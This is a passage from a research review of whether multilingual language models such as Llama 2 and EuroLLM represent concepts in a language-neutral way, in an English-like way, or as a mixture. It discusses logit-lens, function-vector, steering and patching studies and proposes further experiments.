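| Explanation | What the average contains | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A language-neutral concept | BOOK itself, which all five words share | The concept changes with the languages the model knows or the languages in the average |
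| An English-like representation | Something close to the English "book" | Languages share concepts in a model that never learned English, or the average keeps distinctions that English words lack |
| A mixture | Five separate vectors, of which the model uses the strongest | The average beats every single language, or the model cannot pick one vector out of a blend |

More than one of these can be partly true. For example, the languages could share a concept that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones, or they could share most of a concept while each has a part of its own.

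### The case for a language-neutral concept

The best evidence for a language-neutral concept comes from EuroLLM. For most language pairs, averages that left out English and both languages of the target prompt worked at least as well as ordinary translation.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* that translations into different languages rely on many of the same components, whereas language-specific concepts would require separate components for each pair of languages. A function vector represents a task rather than a word. To build one, researchers give the model examples of the task, average the output of each of the attention heads that contribute most to the right answers, and sum the averages. Adding the vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely to do the task without examples.

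Laiyk and colleagues built function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish examples in three small models, and tested them on 120 new English words. On average, the vectors moved the right translation up the model's ranking in all ten languages they tried, including Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. For "password", one vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points and slightly raised the probabilities of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words. Depending on the model, the three translation directions shared six to eight of their ten most important attention heads.

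These results are evidence against the model using a separate mechanism for each language pair. But every example involved translating from English, so the results are equally consistent with an English-like concept and a language-neutral one. A word can also rise thousands of places in the ranking and still be far from the top.

The simplest version of the neutral explanation also assumes that a vector's language part is separate from the rest. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested whether languages behave as separate directions. They took eight Germanic and Romance languages, which form 28 pairs, and estimated one direction for each pair. For English and French, this was the average difference between the vectors of translated words, using the vectors with which the model scores output tokens. They measured the overlap between two directions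 $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ as

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The correction keeps correlations that run through the entire vocabulary from looking like overlap between two particular directions.

Most directions with no language in common were nearly at right angles, as often happens in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Marinov and colleagues therefore focus on the exceptions, which tracked how closely the languages are related. This suggests that the language-specific parts of related languages may cancel less completely in an average. For example, two such parts of length 2 have an average of length 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 1.73 if their cosine is 0.5. However, the study covers only two language families, and its directions come from the output vectors,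 not from the activations averaged into a mean concept vector.

### English as the internal language

The idea that Llama 2 works internally in English comes largely from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 90% of Llama 2's training text is English and only 0.13% is Chinese. Wendler and colleagues gave the model translation prompts and applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer. When the prompt asked for the Chinese word for the French "fleur" (flower), neither the Chinese nor the English word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply and then declined, and 花 overtook it only near the end. The pattern held for three sizes of Llama 2 and also appeared in a fill-in-the-blank task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese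 rose alongside that of English.

The lens can show "flower" even if the model has not translated "fleur" into English. It compares an activation only with the vectors for output tokens, and much of the activation may not affect that comparison. In the following invented example, an activation with no English component still produces an English word. The first number represents the concept FLOWER, the second represents language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and the third represents information that later layers use but that does not affect the comparison.

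| | Concept | Language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Token "flower" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Token 花 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

The logit is 8 for "flower" and 6 for 花, so if these were the only two tokens, "flower" would get a probability of 88%. The activation favours neither language, but "flower" is more likely because the English token lies closer to the concept. The largest number in the activation does not affect the result.

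Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations in Llama 2 70B align with the output tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The activations scored only about 20% through layer 70, including the layers where the lens showed English, and rose to about 30% in the last ten layers, where Chinese replaced English. Wendler and colleagues therefore concluded that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English, rather than with English words.

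Their evidence also comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer, whereas a mean concept vector comes from the word the model has to translate. English could influence the answer without being part of the vector for "Buch".

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make a stronger case for English. They applied the lens to whole sentences written by four models to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which has the most multilingual training of the four. English appeared most often for nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, it appeared much less often for grammatical words such as prepositions.

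Schut and colleagues also tested whether vectors from English sentences affect what the models write. To steer a model towards a topic such as animals, they took activations for sentences about animals, subtracted activations for a contrasting set of sentences, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it wrote. Across 72 target words, vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the models had a universal representation, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

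This evidence is causal, unlike a lens reading, but it has another possible explanation. All the languages could lead to one neutral concept that the model reaches more reliably from English, its strongest language. The English vector would then work better because it contains less noise. In EuroLLM, vectors from English words did no better than the many-language average when the output was Mandarin or Russian, which also makes it doubtful that every concept has to pass through English.

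*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in their intermediate layers, and that the logit lens can interpret these layers through the model's dominant training language. It reports similar behavior in models that process images and audio. An image contains no words to translate, so any English words found in the model's intermediate layers may be the nearest labels for what the image shows.

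Training models without English is a more direct test. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared circuits formed even without English or any dominant language, so sharing does not require English. A model trained mostly on English may still develop a shared space that is biased towards English.

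*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing its circuits. One result, as summarised in Willison's post *27th March 2025*, is that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic's overview, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that English, French and Chinese share features, which are interpretable patterns that recur in the model's activations. Because English is one of these languages, the overlap does not rule out an English-like representation.

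Concepts that English has no separate word for would allow a sharper test. I have not seen this test in the studies above, so it is only a proposal.

 

Chinese, Hungarian and Korean each have different words for an older brother (哥哥, "bátya", "형") and a younger one (弟弟, "öcs", "남동생"). An experimenter could average the Hungarian and Korean vectors for OLDER BROTHER and insert the result into a prompt that asks for a Chinese translation. If the average contained only the equivalent of "brother", the model should choose between the two Chinese words much as it does when it translates the English word. If it reliably wrote 哥哥, the average must have kept information that "brother" lacks. The average could still resemble the English phrase "older brother", so the test would rule out only translation through a single English word.

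### Testing for a mixture

The mixture explanation is most plausible for the Llama 2 experiment, in which Dumas and colleagues included the Chinese answer among the five source words. The model could have used the Chinese vector and ignored the rest.

In a related test, Schut and colleagues blended activations from prompts about capital cities in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in Dutch and English. If the languages share the fact, every blend should preserve it, just as averaging preserves a shared concept. The blends were generally more accurate than one language and less accurate than the other. This counts against strong interference, which would make blends less accurate than either language. But it also fits a mixture in which the model switches from one language's vector to the other's as the proportions change.

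Five further tests could help distinguish a mixture from a shared concept. They are proposals, although existing studies cover parts of some of them.

The simplest check is to compare the average with the best single language. If the model only uses the strongest vector, the average should not do better. The best language may differ from word to word, so the experimenter should choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another. Otherwise, some of that language's apparent advantage will be luck.

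Another test is to average vectors for different concepts. The experimenter could take the German "Buch" (book), the Dutch "citroen" (lemon), the Chinese "云" (cloud), the Spanish "puerta" (door) and the Russian "собака" (dog), rescale their vectors to the same length, and insert the average. If the model confidently translates one of the five words, it can pick a single vector out of a blend, so a working average for BOOK would be weak evidence that the languages share a concept. If it translates none of them reliably, the five vectors for BOOK must reinforce one another in a way that unrelated vectors do not. They could still do this without having a part in common, if each separately made the model more likely to output 书 (book) and these effects added up.

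To test that possibility, the experimenter could estimate a direction for BOOK from the Dutch and Spanish words, remove it from the vector for the Russian "книга", and have the model translate the result. This should harm the translation more than removing a direction for LEMON if the languages share a concept, but no more than that if their vectors have nothing in common. Acevedo and colleagues removed directions of this kind from sentence vectors in DeepSeek-V3, but they measured the effect on similarity rather than on translation.

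Leaving out related languages would show whether the result depends mainly on a close relative of the output language. For Chinese output, the average should exclude Cantonese and Japanese as well as Mandarin, because all three share many written characters. The EuroLLM averages for English output nearly meet this standard, since they contain no other Germanic language. For comparison, the experimenter should leave out an equal number of unrelated languages, because a smaller average may do worse regardless of which languages are removed.

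The last proposal is to patch only a few middle layers. In both translation studies, the patch ran from a starting layer to the final one, so later tokens could attend to patched vectors at several layers. An average might succeed under those conditions because different languages' vectors are usable at different layers. That explanation would be less likely if a single average inserted at layer 12 of Llama 2 were enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, because later tokens may already have picked up information about the original word. The experimenter would therefore need to patch a single-language vector at the same layer for comparison.

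### How much English and Mandarin share

If concepts are neutral, English and Mandarin should share them despite their different scripts and vocabularies. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, measured this in five models. They grouped the activations from English and Mandarin texts into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. Then they ran 5,000 translated sentence pairs through the models and recorded how each sentence's activations were distributed over the clusters. The overlap between the two sentences in a pair is

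$$\sum_c \min(p_{\text{en},c},\, p_{\text{zh},c})$$

where $p_{\text{en},c}$ and $p_{\text{zh},c}$ are the shares of cluster $c$ in the English and the Mandarin sentence. For example, if the shares are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in English and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in Mandarin, the overlap is 0.7. As a baseline, Specht and colleagues shuffled the Mandarin sentences so that they no longer matched the English ones.

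| Model | Overlap of translations | Overlap of shuffled pairs | Difference | Largest difference at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

The first three columns of figures are averages over all layers. GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, shows almost no sharing. In the Llama and Qwen models, translations overlap more than shuffled pairs, but shuffled pairs still overlap 80–86% as much as translations do. Raw overlap would also be misleading for comparing model sizes, because it is highest in the largest Qwen model, which has the smallest difference of the three between translations and shuffled pairs.

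The languages may share more than these differences indicate. The method typically left more than half of the tokens outside any cluster. It could also put "book" and "书" into separate clusters because their language parts differ, even if their concept parts are identical. Some of the difference may also come from something other than meaning. Much of it is in clusters without a label, and Specht and colleagues suggest that punctuation and sentence structure may contribute.

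### How a second language changes English concepts

Even a concept that languages share may depend on which languages the model knows. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German). They compared where the models placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 scales, such as one from red to white, where "wedding dress" might lie closer to red in one model than in another.

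Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first found the rotation that best matched the two models' vectors for 3,000 other English words. For each scale, they then calculated the average disagreement between models $a$ and $b$:

$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\langle x_w^a, u^a\rangle - \langle x_w^b, u^b\rangle\right|$$

Here $C$ is the set of 1,000 concepts, $x_w^a$ is the vector for concept $w$ in model $a$, and $u^a$ is the direction from one end of the scale to the other in that model. If "wedding dress" scores 0.2 in one model and 0.5 in the other, it contributes a disagreement of 0.3. The researchers subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting points.

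The result was above zero in all 32 comparisons. When both models had seen the same amount of English, the median over the eight languages was 0.16 with shared English documents and 0.18 with separate ones. When the models had the same total training, the medians were 0.53 and 0.32. In those comparisons the English-only model had seen twice as much English, which may partly explain the higher medians. The disagreement was greatest in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for shared concepts.

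A second language can therefore change how English concepts relate to one another. This is evidence against a strictly language-neutral concept, which would be the same whichever languages a model learned. The 1,000 concepts came from areas such as religion, kinship, food and law, so the effect may be smaller for everyday objects such as books. The models were also far smaller than Llama 2 and learned from at most about 100 million tokens.

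### Models that know only one language

Representations in different languages may also be similar because the languages describe the same world. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tests this with the Goldfish models, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The models have separate vocabularies, parameters and training texts. In the main comparison, English made up at most 0.1% of the other languages' training text.

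The study first uses CKA, a measure that compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one model with the pattern in another. CKA equals 1 when the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Over 36 pairs of languages, the average was 0.76 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. On one of the four datasets, English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64.

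The researchers then used about 4,000 translated sentence pairs to calculate a rotation from one model's vectors to another's. For new sentences, the nearest vector after the rotation belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

Finally, they took the English model's rotated vector for one country and patched it into five other models' prompts about a different country's capital. The patch raised the probability of the first country's capital in 66–85% of cases, depending on the target language. Patches within a single model raised it in 76–98% of cases, and random vectors raised it in about half. Any increase counts as a success, so the patched model did not necessarily name that capital.

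Without the rotation, the patches did worse than random vectors. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the English model represents BOOK as (1, 0) and LEMON as (0, 1). The French model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with BOOK at (0, 1) and LEMON at (−1, 0). The concepts are equally far apart in both models, but the French vector for BOOK is the same as the English vector for LEMON. The average of the two BOOK vectors, (0.5, 0.5), is halfway between BOOK and LEMON in the English model.

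For an average to be usable, the vectors need common coordinates as well as similar structure. Averages work in Llama 2 and EuroLLM without any rotation, so the representations in these models must have more in common across languages than those in the Goldfish models do. However, training on several languages at once could have placed separate copies of a concept close together without merging them.

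Another study of the Goldfish models, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, reports that patches can steer another model's predictions in the right direction without rotation, especially in early and intermediate layers. This conflicts with the worse-than-random result. Both studies use the same family of models, so the difference may come from the prompts or the scoring.

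### Words without a ready translation

Averaging requires words with the same meaning in several languages, which excludes the concepts most likely to be specific to one language. Where translations are only approximate, averaging weakens whatever only one language expresses, as it weakened CASTLE in the LOCK example. The German "Heimat", for instance, means a home or homeland but also implies a feeling of belonging. Averaging it with four words that barely express that feeling would largely remove it. The model could translate this average correctly and still have a specifically German concept that the average no longer represents.

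A vector from a single word is better suited to such concepts. For "Waldeinsamkeit", which Dumas and colleagues did not test, an experimenter could insert the German vector into an English definition prompt. But the word combines "Wald" (forest) and "Einsamkeit" (solitude), so the model could write "solitude in the forest" by translating the parts. The Portuguese "saudade", a longing for something absent, does not have this problem. If the model defined it well in Portuguese but the patch produced only "sadness" in English, part of the concept would not have transferred.

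The evidence covers abstract and culture-bound words better than untranslatable ones. The EuroLLM study included abstract nouns such as "poverty" and "absence", and its averages worked for many concepts but often failed for rare ones. *Double Trouble* shows that culture-bound concepts can shift with a model's second language, although its main analysis uses only English words. Wendler and colleagues recommend borrowing experiments from psycholinguistics, where researchers have found that a concept can carry different emotional values in different languages.

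An experimenter could also use averages to look for such differences. She could build one average for WEDDING DRESS from languages whose speakers traditionally associate weddings with white, such as German, Dutch and French, and another from languages whose speakers traditionally associate them with red, such as Chinese, Hindi and Vietnamese. She would then insert each average into the same English prompt and compare the probabilities of "white" and "red". If these probabilities differed more between the two averages than they do for a concept such as BOOK, the averages would have kept some of their source languages' associations.
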